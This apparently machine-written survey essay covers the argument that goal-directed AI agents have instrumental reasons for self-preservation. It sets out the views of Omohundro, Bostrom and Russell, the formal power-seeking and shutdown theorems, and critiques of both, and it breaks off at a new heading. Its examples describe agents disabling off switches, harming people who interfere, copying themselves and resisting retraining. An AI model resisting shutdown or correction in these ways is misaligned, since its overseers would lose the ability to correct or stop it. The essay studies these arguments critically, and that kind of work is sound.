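# Self-preservation as an instrumental goal, and whether it depends on telling real outcomes from simulated ones

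## Why would an agent with a distant goal protect itself?

In artificial intelligence research, self-preservation means acting so as to remain able to act. A machine can do this without valuing its own existence. Suppose its designers give it a goal that is years away and depends on its work. If someone switches it off next week, the work stops and less of the goal is achieved. A machine that chooses actions by their predicted results therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Philosophers and computer scientists call this kind of self-preservation *instrumental*, because the machine pursues it only as a means to its goal.

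As early as 1951, in a radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game*, 2016). The best-known early argument that a machine would have reason to stop them is in computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell later developed the versions that most people now encounter.

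### The terms

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions based on the results it predicts from them. A route planner that compares journeys before picking one is an agent, but a thermostat is not, because it switches at a set temperature without predicting anything. An agent's *final goal* is what it values for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is one it pursues only because it helps achieve a final goal. For example, a gardener waters plants in June to have tomatoes in August. Verbs such as "want" and "value" describe how an agent ranks outcomes and chooses actions, and do not imply that it has feelings.

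Theorists often write an agent's goals as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent unsure what an action will lead to can calculate the action's *expected utility* by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding up the results. *Reward*, by contrast, is the numerical signal that engineers train a learning system to increase. Training on reward shapes what a system does, but we can't infer from that training alone what final goal, if any, the system ends up with.

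An agent's *horizon* is how far into the future the outcomes it cares about extend. Some agents care about the far future, but less than they care about tomorrow. For each step of delay, such an agent multiplies an outcome's value by a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a win a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of a win now. With γ at 0.9, it counts for about 0.003 per cent. A goal is distant enough for the argument to apply if it lies beyond the point when the agent might be shut down and the agent still gives it weight.

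*Shutdown* stops an agent from acting, temporarily or permanently. With software, what stops depends on what the operator does. The operator can end the running process but keep the stored model, the file from which anyone with a suitable computer can restart the system. The operator can also delete that file, or keep the system running but retrain it to pursue something else, so that nothing works for the old goal any more. *Shutdown resistance* is any behaviour that prevents or delays shutdown, whatever its cause, so it includes a program ignoring a stop command because of a bug.

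Outcomes can also be real or simulated. A delivery robot that hands over a parcel produces a real outcome, but when the same control program steers a robot in a simulator, nobody receives a parcel. A *simulated outcome* is an event in a computer model or staged environment that represents an effect in the outside world without causing it. A *test* is a situation that someone has arranged to see how an agent behaves, and its apparent stakes may not be real. Some tests use simulations, but an examiner can also test a robot with real parcels. A shutdown can be simulated too. Pressing an off switch that exists only in the simulator stops the simulated robot but leaves the control program running.

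### The argument, step by step

With these terms the argument is short.

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. It predicts that more of this goal will come about if it keeps operating than if it stops.
3. It chooses the action that it predicts will achieve most.
4. So, where some action would make its shutdown less likely, the agent has a reason to take that action.

The argument that such an agent would protect itself depends mostly on the prediction that continued operation will achieve more of the goal. For some goals, this is true by definition. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess, which plays none once it is turned off. No other machine can substitute for it, because the goal is its own play. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the general point that if a goal requires the agent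 to operate for some length of time, however short, then shutdown before that time is up necessarily means achieving less of the goal.

Goals about the state of the world are different, because an agent's shutdown doesn't always make them harder to achieve. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) discusses a machine that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. The machine acquires a strong incentive to preserve itself, *assuming* it predicts fewer paperclips if it stops working. If it expected its owners to replace it with a faster paperclip machine, the same reasoning would favour shutdown.

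Omohundro uses an argument from economics to explain why an agent would choose what it predicts will achieve most. In Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, he appeals to the expected utility theorem, under which an agent must behave as if it maximised some expected utility or else leave itself open to exploitation. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, wasting time and fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors exploit such faults when they find them, and Omohundro expects that a machine able to redesign itself would remove even the faults that nobody has exploited yet.

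Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, doubts that the pressure to be coherent is so general. He notes that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of fixing them. Real systems may therefore fall well short of the ideal chooser. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because an agent that only tends to pick the option it predicts will do better still has a reason to protect itself, though it will act on that reason less reliably.

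Three further premises usually go unstated. One is that the agent can foresee its shutdown. An ordinary chess program cannot, because it calculates only over board positions, and these don't represent the program being switched off. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, uses this to object to Omohundro, arguing that a program's goals have meaning only within the space of options its makers defined for it. The objection is right about existing chess software. It is weaker against the robot Omohundro has in mind, which acts in the physical world and models the effects of its actions. The post itself also raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space.

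The agent must also be able to affect its shutdown. If it expects to be switched off on Friday and can't change the odds, it has no reason to resist, though it may still hurry to finish by Thursday. The drawbacks of resisting must not outweigh what the agent would achieve by staying on. Resistance can take time and resources or provoke a worse response, and the agent may care about obeying its operators. We can't determine from this argument alone how large the drawbacks and benefits are.

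### Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell

The three classic statements agree on the mechanism and differ a good deal in how much they claim.

Omohundro makes the strongest claim. He writes in his abstract that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have a set of "drives", including self-protection, and he defines a drive as a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He opens the conference paper (Omohundro 2008) with a chess-playing robot and writes, "Without special precautions, it will resist being turned off". He says the robot will also try to break into other machines and copy itself. His definition of a drive allows a large exception, since designers who counteract the tendency may remove it. He also says the reasoning does not apply to "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, though he thinks these are irrelevant to most real systems.

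Omohundro (2013) gives his fullest account of the chess robot in a later text, *Rational agents have universal drives*. Onlookers ask a roboticist about safety and are told that the robot can always be unplugged. But an unplugged robot wins no games, so its utility function scores that outcome very low, and a robot that maximises expected utility will adopt the subgoal of preventing it. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it will look for a way to stop the roboticist permanently. A utility function based only on chess victories gives it no reason to avoid murder. The example is vivid because Omohundro gives the robot no competing values, so nothing can outweigh what it gains by protecting itself. A robot built to win at chess *and* to leave people unharmed would need a separate analysis.

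The same text describes how such a system would protect itself, and most of the measures resemble ordinary engineering precautions: hardened casings, redundant data with error detection, information stored at several sites, and defences against intrusion. The system may also run many copies of itself, so that losing any one matters less, and set up proxies to work for its goals. Omohundro thinks the original would still care about its own survival, because each system is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

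Bostrom goes further in separating the goal from the machine that pursues it. Software agents can change bodies and make exact duplicates, so preserving one particular implementation "need not be an important instrumental value" for them. They still have reason to keep the goal pursued, and he suggests that continuity of goals might be a key aspect of survival for such agents. He calls the preservation of final goals "in a sense even more fundamental than survival" as an instrumental motive. On this view, a paperclip machine that could hand over to a perfect duplicate would have little reason to prevent its own shutdown, but it would still have strong reason to resist retraining that could change its goal.

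An agent's survival can also conflict with keeping its goals unchanged. Omohundro gives the example of defeated military systems, which would accept changes that keep some of their original goals rather than be completely destroyed. Such a system gives up part of its goal so that it survives to pursue the rest.

Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal lies at least partly in the future. In "many scenarios", if the agent still exists later, it could act to make success more likely. So even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, it would care "to some degree" about surviving as a means to its goal, "under a fairly wide range of conditions". Bostrom doesn't claim that this holds under all conditions, or say how much the agent would care.

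This is one instance of what Bostrom calls the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some things would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom pairs this with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence that it will value what people value, and the instrumental reasons shared by agents with different goals become one of the few ways to predict how it might behave.

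Russell gives the best-known version of the argument in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). He imagines a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has "a strong incentive" to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Omohundro says an agent "will" protect itself, while Russell claims only an incentive, though a strong one. The argument applies even to a goal that is minutes away, as long as someone might press the switch before the robot gets the coffee.

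Russell pressed the point harder in a 2019 online exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The computer scientist Yann LeCun had shared an opinion piece under the heading "don't fear the Terminator". Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process, a formal model in which an agent moves between states and collects reward. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a "human" in the model has some probability of switching it off, and a button switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, however small that probability is. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a response to the debate, quotes Russell as saying that the agent has "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully". Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and it is one for that model.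 But the model builds in the argument's unstated premises: the agent knows about the switch, has a button that deals with it, and values nothing except coffee. Russell also mentions no penalty for pressing the button. The example doesn't establish whether the agents people actually build are in that position.

### Survival as a means

People find it hard to think of self-preservation without thinking of fear, which Bostrom explains by saying that humans usually value survival for its own sake. A machine might too, if someone built it that way. But instinct, fear, a final goal of surviving and an instrumental reason to survive can all produce similar behaviour. An instinct is a disposition that evolution or a designer has put in, and it operates whether or not it helps with anything else. Fear is a feeling, and Fisher's *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* asks whether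 an artificial agent would or should fear death, and how that would relate to sensible forms of self-preservation. An agent with a final goal of surviving values its own continued existence for its own sake. An agent with an instrumental reason to survive may have no such instinct, fear or final goal.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues use the argument to answer critics who had said that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself. Even a robot that is, other things being equal, indifferent between life and death must avoid death if death would prevent it from achieving its goal. Omohundro extends the logic to committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. A company, for example, can fight a winding-up order in court without feeling fear. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) makes the same point, that survival is a useful subgoal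 because most ways of achieving a goal depend on the system still working, not because life is desirable.

If Russell's robot protected itself only to deliver the coffee, it would have no reason to resist being turned off once the coffee is on the table. If it valued survival for its own sake, it would keep guarding the switch. Likewise, the paperclip machine that expects a better successor would step aside if it valued survival only as a means of making paperclips, but not if it had a survival instinct. Someone who only sees a machine block its off switch cannot tell why it does so. To find out, they would have to vary how much the machine's survival helps its goal and see whether its behaviour changes.

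Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for a related reason. It suggests an urge that the agent feels and may sometimes resist through willpower. He gives the counterexample of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with many other aims. Yet nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to do it.

### Having a reason and acting on it

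The tax return also shows that having a reason to do something doesn't mean an agent will do it. People with every reason to file still forget, file late, or decide to accept the fine. An agent's reason to avoid shutdown is likewise only one consideration in favour of avoiding it. Whether the agent does so depends on whether it notices that consideration, whether it can act on it, and what counts against it. *The Veto Variable*, which defends an argument of this family, concedes to its critics that knowing which way a consideration pushes, but not how strongly, yields "an incentive, not a prediction". It is safest to read Omohundro's "will resist" as shorthand for a claim about very capable agents that value nothing else of importance.

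Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, and so more likely to act on them. He warns that convergent reasons still do not make its behaviour easy to predict, because it may find means that no human thought of. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing a far stronger chess program, whose win a person can foresee without being able to foresee its next move. The comparison helps only if the program is trying to win. An intelligent agent that cares more about deferring to its operators than about finishing its task will see the reason to resist them but will not act on it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that substantial additional assumptions are needed to conclude that convergent instrumental reasons lead to catastrophic trouble with shutdown.

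So the informal argument shows that an agent with a distant goal has a reason to protect itself under certain conditions, but it leaves two questions open. The first is when those conditions hold: for how many goals, over what time horizons, and despite what downsides to self-protection. This question includes whether designers can build an agent that works towards a distant goal without those conditions holding.

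The second question is whether the incentive for self-preservation requires a goal about the real world and an agent able to tell real consequences from simulated ones. The agent predicts that more of its goal will "come about", but that phrase leaves open whether this happens in the real world or in a simulation, which may matter. A delivery robot that cares about real parcels and knows it is in a simulator gains no deliveries by guarding a simulated switch. If it cannot tell, it may guard the switch anyway. If its goal is a number in its own memory, the difference between real and simulated may not matter to it. Bostrom notes in a footnote that a superintelligent agent might give significant probability to living in a computer simulation, and that its instrumental reasons would then depend on what kind of simulation it guessed it was in.

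## Does the argument hold for most goals?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis confuses what would help an agent achieve a goal with what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

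Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* applies this to self-preservation. Suppose a delivery robot values finishing its round at 10 and obeying its operators at 30. It will shut down when they tell it to, even though staying on would help it finish the round. To predict that agents will resist shutdown, we would have to show that survival serves an agent's whole set of goals, weighted as the agent weights them, and that this is true for a wide range of goal sets.

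A defender can answer that the argument doesn't require the agent to have only one goal, since a utility function can cover everything an agent cares about. This keeps the argument valid, but it still depends on the prediction that the agent would achieve more of what it cares about by staying on. For an agent with a rich set of goals, that prediction is an open question, and nobody can show that it holds for most such sets by thinking of examples.

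Thorstad sees some reason to expect language models to have rich sets of goals. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused, saying that the point was to save lives and prevent suffering. This is weak evidence, because what a model says it would do can differ from what it does. Still, the answer drew on considerations beyond the instruction, which Omohundro's chess robot doesn't have.

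Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments need an account of what it is for an action to *promote* a goal. Bostrom's wording is probabilistic, so survival promotes a goal if it raises the chance of achieving it. On a fit-based account, roughly, an action promotes a goal if it brings the world closer to what the agent wants. The two accounts can give different results for survival. If a machine wants exactly a million paperclips but has wire for only half of them, staying on doesn't raise its chance of success, which is zero either way, but it does bring the world closer to the goal. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence. Assuming that the agent maximises expected utility avoids part of this problem, because its utility function already fixes how much half a million paperclips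 are worth, but that is a stronger assumption about the agent.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue, against Bostrom, that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a paperclip machine could let its owners retrain it to make staples without reasoning badly about means and ends. Their argument doesn't affect the machine's reason to keep running while its goal is still to make paperclips.

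### Counting reward functions

Since nobody can list all possible goals, some researchers have tried to count them. The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot, with a finite number of states. A *reward function* gives every state a number, which the agent collects for each time step it spends there. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy maximizes total reward after discounting by γ.

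Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function. They take a reward function, shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, and call the resulting family an *orbit*. They say an action tends to be optimal if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the alternative. This definition lets them talk about "most" reward functions without saying how likely any of them is.

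A small example shows why shutdown is optimal for only a minority of reward functions. A robot stands in front of four doors. One leads to shutdown and three lead to rooms, and the robot can stay for good behind whichever door it takes. Shutdown is modeled as a state like the others, with a reward that keeps accruing, except that the robot can never leave it. (It therefore corresponds to deleting every copy of the stored model, not to ending a process that someone could restart.) With γ near 1, the few moves it takes to reach a door hardly matter, so the robot does best by ending up in the state with the highest reward. If the four rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so shutdown is optimal for 1 in 4 reward functions.

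Shuffling the rewards gives the same answer without any probabilities. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 4 in six of them. In any of those six, swapping shutdown's reward with a room's makes the robot prefer that room. There are three rooms, so for each assignment that favours shutdown there are three that don't. With 999 rooms, shutdown would be optimal for only 1 reward function in 1,000.

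The general proof also works by swapping. Suppose the long-run patterns of behaviour available to the agent on one route include a relabelled copy of those on another. Then for every reward function that favours the route with fewer patterns, some shuffle of it favours the route with more. An agent in a state it can't leave has only one long-run pattern available, which is to stay there. Turner and colleagues conclude that policies that maximise average reward, the limiting case in which γ reaches 1, tend to avoid shutdown whenever the agent could settle in several other states. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, moving into a ghost ends the game, while other moves keep thousands of long-run patterns available. Most reward functions favour staying alive there, though most of them don't resemble the game's actual score.

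They also define an agent's *power* in a state as, roughly, the reward per time step it could collect from there by acting optimally, averaged over reward functions. For rewards drawn evenly from 0 to 1, power is 1/2 in a shutdown state, where the agent has to take whatever reward it finds. It is 2/3 in a state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay, because 2/3 is the average of the higher of two draws. Avoiding shutdown therefore counts as seeking power. This definition doesn't make seeking power optimal, though. In an appendix, they build an environment where one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal only a third of the time.

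Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the whole environment, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also accept that designers are more likely to choose some reward functions in an orbit than others, because designers usually try to specify a good one.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It finds the same tendency in a range of decision procedures that are *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing a parameter such as the reward can redirect them to other outcomes. The result covers many more kinds of agent, but it still describes most settings of the parameter, not any one trained system.

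### What the count leaves out

Thorstad tests the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network, and each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states in which the agent can stay, and three rooms lie outside it, then the highest reward is inside Dreamland for 97 out of 100 reward functions. The argument that most agents would avoid shutdown therefore also implies that most would enter Dreamland and never leave.

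If agents would enter Dreamland, offering it to them would be an easy remedy for shutdown resistance. But they might not enter, because a capable agent would notice that counting one sheep is much like counting another and would value all these states about equally. In that case, Thorstad argues, we can predict little about an agent's choice from the number of states, and this applies to the original theorem too.

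This objection identifies a real weakness, because the figure of 1 in 4 for the robot depends on treating shutdown as one outcome and the rooms as three. If the model distinguished three ways of being off, the figure would be 1 in 2. Defending the original count requires a reason to think that an agent's prospects while running differ in ways the agent cares about, and that its prospects after shutdown differ less. This is plausible for a chess player, because its future games can go well or badly and every way of being off scores zero. But that is a claim about the content of the goal, and the counting argument was meant to avoid such claims.

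Thorstad also questions whether the shuffled reward functions are relevant to any particular agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down. Most shuffles of those values would keep it running, but the agent acts on the values it has. The shuffles matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street, where he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options steeply increases the number of shuffles on which he commits a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

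### Goals that fit the training

We therefore need to know how agents acquire their goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take training into account. They accept that a trained agent may not learn to pursue the reward that its trainers used, citing Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. They assume instead that it learns some reward function under which its behaviour in training was the best available, and call the set of all such functions the *training-compatible goal set*.

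Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin always sits at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belong to the set. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state, from which it can reach only states it never visited in training. One available action shuts it down. The training data place no limits on the rewards of these unfamiliar states, so swapping the rewards of two such states gives another reward function that fits the training data just as well.

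The proof swaps the shutdown reward s with the reward r of a *recurrent* state, one the agent can keep returning to. V is the number of visits the agent can expect to make to the recurrent state, with later visits discounted by γ. Unlike in the earlier theorem, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once.

1. If shutdown is optimal, then s is at least as large as V × r, because the agent could have gone to the recurrent state instead.
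2. If V is greater than 1, it follows that s is greater than r.
3. After the swap, the recurrent state yields V × s in total and shutdown yields only r.
4. Since V × s is greater than r, shutdown is no longer optimal.

Whether V meets the condition depends partly on the discount factor, γ. For a patrol robot that can return to its charging dock on its tenth move and every tenth move after that, V is about 0.6 when γ is 0.9, which is too low for the proof to apply, but rises to about 9.6 when γ is 0.99, which is high enough.

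If n recurrent states meet the condition, each gives a different swap, so at least n out of every n + 1 goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For the robot with three rooms, that minimum is again 3 in 4, but the true share can be far higher. With γ at 0.99, a room that the robot can enter on its next move and never has to leave is worth 100 times a single visit. If rewards are drawn evenly from 0 to 1, shutdown is then the best option for about 1 reward function in 4 million, compared with 1 in 4 when the shutdown reward kept accruing. The two figures differ only because the modeller counts the shutdown reward once in one case and at every step in the other, and it is hard to see what fact about a real machine would decide between them.

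Krakovna and Kramar list several simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent cannot return to familiar states from the new situation. Their argument depends most on the assumption that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the set.

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* disputes the assumption that every set of values consistent with an agent's past behaviour is equally likely. If you came across an unattended albino snake, something you had never seen before, you could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Under that assumption, your chance of walking away would be at most a half, and it would fall with each new misdeed that someone thought of. But people who have learned not to steal don't have to learn it again for each new species. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also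 learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases with high reliability.

This seems right as a criticism of equal likelihood, and CoinRun supports it in part. The agent carried over the wrong goal, as Krakovna and Kramar fear, but it went to the end of the level, where its training gave it good reason to go, and not to a random spot. So a trained agent can misjudge what its trainers wanted it to do about shutdown, but we would have to examine its training to find out how likely that is, because we can't learn this by counting reward functions. Thorstad concedes that current training may give systems too little experience of shutdown requests.

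### An agent and its off button

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about shutdown that doesn't involve counting goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives a version in which an agent has a button that shuts it down. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone will press it with a certain probability. The agent can lower that probability by trying to prevent the press, or raise it by trying to press the button itself. Thornley shows that the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, and will reliably try to press the button if it has the opposite preference.

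He needs six assumptions about the agent, whose preferences range over *lotteries*, that is, over possible outcomes together with their probabilities:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Given two lotteries, it likes a higher chance of the one it prefers.
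- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between lotteries that it ranks equally.
- It plans by backward induction, which means that it predicts what it would choose later and decides what to do now in the light of that.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.

Suppose the agent values the prospect where the button stays unpressed at 10 and the prospect where it is pressed at 4, and can cut the probability of a press from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7, and trying to prevent the press has an expected value of 9.4. The last assumption rules out any loss from the attempt itself, so the agent tries to prevent the press.

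The conclusion is close to what Omohundro and Russell had argued informally. The theorem is useful because it narrows down how an agent that doesn't resist shutdown would have to differ from one that does. For example, the agent might have no preference between running for longer and running for less time, and some researchers are trying to train agents like that. The theorem doesn't establish how many agents prefer the prospect in which the shutdown button isn't pressed.

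*Revisiting the shutdown problem* does not dispute the first five assumptions. It considers what happens when somebody asks the agent to shut down, which Thornley's model leaves out. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but once Thorstad has asked, it would rather drop it. Likewise, a request can change an agent's beliefs. If people urgently want the agent to stop, that is evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster, so an agent that satisfies all six assumptions may come to prefer the pressed prospect.

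The request can also affect what the agent has preferences about, because preventing a button press after a plea to stop is different from preventing one that nobody has mentioned. An agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between defying a request and honouring it, so the last assumption doesn't hold for that agent.

Both effects require an agent that either thinks its operators may know something it doesn't or minds going against them. *The Veto Variable* describes an agent that does neither. It regards its goal as settled and doesn't see a human override as a possible correction, so a shutdown request would only warn it that someone was about to press the button. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the argument can assume agents like this, but he says they need to state the assumption and argue for it. He is also asking specifically about agents whose continued operation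 would cause a catastrophe, where a request carries the most weight. Even if he is right about those, there could still be agents that ignore a routine request in order to finish a routine task.

### Random desires and no bias towards survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants his opponents' premise that an artificial agent's desires might be anything, but still finds no tendency towards self-preservation. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Her desires assign a number to every *world*, meaning every way things could turn out as far as she knows, and she picks the option with the highest expected utility. We know nothing about her desires, so Gallow draws them at random under three conditions. Every world has the same expected value. Each world's value is equally likely to be above or below that expectation by any given amount. Each world's value is also independent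 of the values of all the others.

He proves that for any two options in a one-off decision, random desires are as likely to favour the first over the second as the reverse. If Sia has to choose once between resisting shutdown and accepting it, the two choices are equally likely.

With three or more options, some biases do appear. One is towards options that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an option that could lead to many different worlds is an average over all of them, so the highs and lows tend to cancel out. An option that leads to a single world involves no averaging, so it is more often the best available and also more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration, this bias alone gives three options chances of 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being the best. He also finds a bias towards options that give Sia more choices later and one towards preserving her desires, as Bostrom predicted.

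He finds no bias towards survival, and thinks leaving less to chance could even count against surviving. If Sia is highly disruptive, the future may be harder to predict with her in it than without her.

These results are compatible with those of Turner and colleagues, as the robot with four doors shows. Between shutdown and any single room, each has the higher reward half the time, as Gallow's theorem requires. But shutdown is the best of the four options only a quarter of the time, because there are three rooms, and the robot has to stay on to enter any of them.

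Now suppose that a robot that stays on is put in one of the three rooms at random instead of choosing one. The goals are just as random and the four outcomes are the same, but staying on is now worth the average of the three rewards instead of the best. If the rewards meet Gallow's conditions, the robot is again as likely to prefer shutting down as staying on.

So the disagreement comes mainly from what each side assumes happens after the decision. In the four-door model, as in the environments that Turner and colleagues use as illustrations, an agent that stays on knows what its later actions will do and can pick the best, while an agent that is shut down makes no more choices. Gallow's even odds apply to decisions with no later choices. When there are later choices, he finds a bias in the same direction as theirs, towards keeping options open. He denies that this is a bias towards survival,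 because keeping options open and staying alive coincide only in some decisions. Another effect can also work against this bias. Gallow told a reader of his draft that an action that opens up more choices is favoured because more plans begin with it, but disfavoured because it leaves more to chance, and that he had no idea which effect would be larger in the reader's example.

In a footnote to *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also notes that many formal studies, including those by Turner and colleagues and by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, start from "small world" decisions, in which different choices can lead to the same outcome. He thinks real agents face "grand world" decisions, in which every outcome includes how it came about and the agent may care about that. In the four-door model, by contrast, a room has the same reward whether or not the robot disobeyed someone to get there. Thornley's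 assumption that the agent doesn't mind interfering with its button leaves out the same kind of fact. If outcomes include their history, "still running with permission" and "still running in defiance of an order" are different outcomes, and an agent may value them very differently.

Gallow has said that he sees room to object to how he spreads probabilities over Sia's desires. The most doubtful of his conditions is the third, which implies that if we learn how much Sia likes a world with a million paperclips, we still know nothing about how much she likes a world with a million and one. Hardly any goal that a person could describe meets this condition. The objection also applies to Turner's count, because shuffling rewards among states can give similar states very different rewards. In practice, similar outcomes usually get similar values, and whether survival helps will depend on which similarities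 matter to the agent.

### Power by default

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He agrees with them that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He notes that earlier theorems make fairly specific assumptions. Several require an agent that maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the environment into separate regions, have the agent distribute resources among them, and set rules for how each region develops and how resources produce more resources. A result that depends on such specific rules gives limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

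Tarsney's own agent can face any decision tree with a finite number of steps, and its utility function covers only final outcomes. He generates utility functions at random, ruling none out in advance, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes does not change a function's probability. He notes that this is close to Turner's shuffling. He counts self-preservation as a form of power because an agent has at least some ability to pursue its goals while alive and none once dead.

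He concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but that the idea may not help much with prediction. This is because we can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals.

In Tarsney's framework, a position is worth as much to an agent as the best lottery it can reach from there. If an agent that stays on could still bring about everything that shutting down now would, then staying on is at least as good for every expected-utility maximiser, and better for some. But staying on often rules out an outcome that shutting down would bring about. For example, an agent that carries on for an hour after being asked to shut down can no longer bring about the outcome in which it complied at once. Each option then offers something the other doesn't, so which is better depends on what the agent wants.

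Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence will predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Such an agent could bring about almost any outcome, so it would lose little by staying on, whatever its goal. A delivery robot has far less power, so to predict whether it would resist shutdown, we would have to know how much weight it gives to delivering its parcels compared with following its instructions.

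## When does the incentive grow, vanish or reverse?

A small calculation shows how such weights combine. Suppose an agent produces one unit of value a day, starting tomorrow, where a unit is whatever its final goal counts, such as a delivered parcel. Its operators are about to shut it down for good, and it can try to stop them. Trying reduces its total by 10 units, through lost work or trouble with the operators, and succeeds half the time. If the agent doesn't try, or tries and fails, it produces nothing more.

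Tomorrow's unit is worth γ today, the next day's is worth γ², and so on. Continuing forever is therefore worth V = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). The agent resists if half of V is more than 10.

| Discount factor γ | Value of continuing, V | Expected gain from resisting | Does it resist at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 | No |
| 0.99 | 99 | 49.5 | Yes |

The three agents have the same goal and differ only in patience. An agent begins to resist when V passes 20, at a γ of about 0.952. At that level of patience, a unit two weeks away counts for about half as much as a unit today.

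The threshold depends on how much the agent loses by trying to resist. If it lost only 0.4 units, even the agent with γ at 0.5 would resist. Russell's coffee robot presses its button however small the chance of a shutdown, because in his model it loses nothing by pressing, so any gain is enough.

Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to prevent a later press of its shutdown button, or to cause one if it prefers to be off. Patience matters even more when the agent must make that sacrifice in advance. An agent with γ = 0.96 would resist a shutdown due tonight, since its expected gain is 12 units. If the shutdown were thirty days away, preventing it would be worth only about 3.5 units today, and the agent would let it happen. With γ = 0.99, preventing it would still be worth about 37 units today, so the agent would act a month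 ahead.

### Successors

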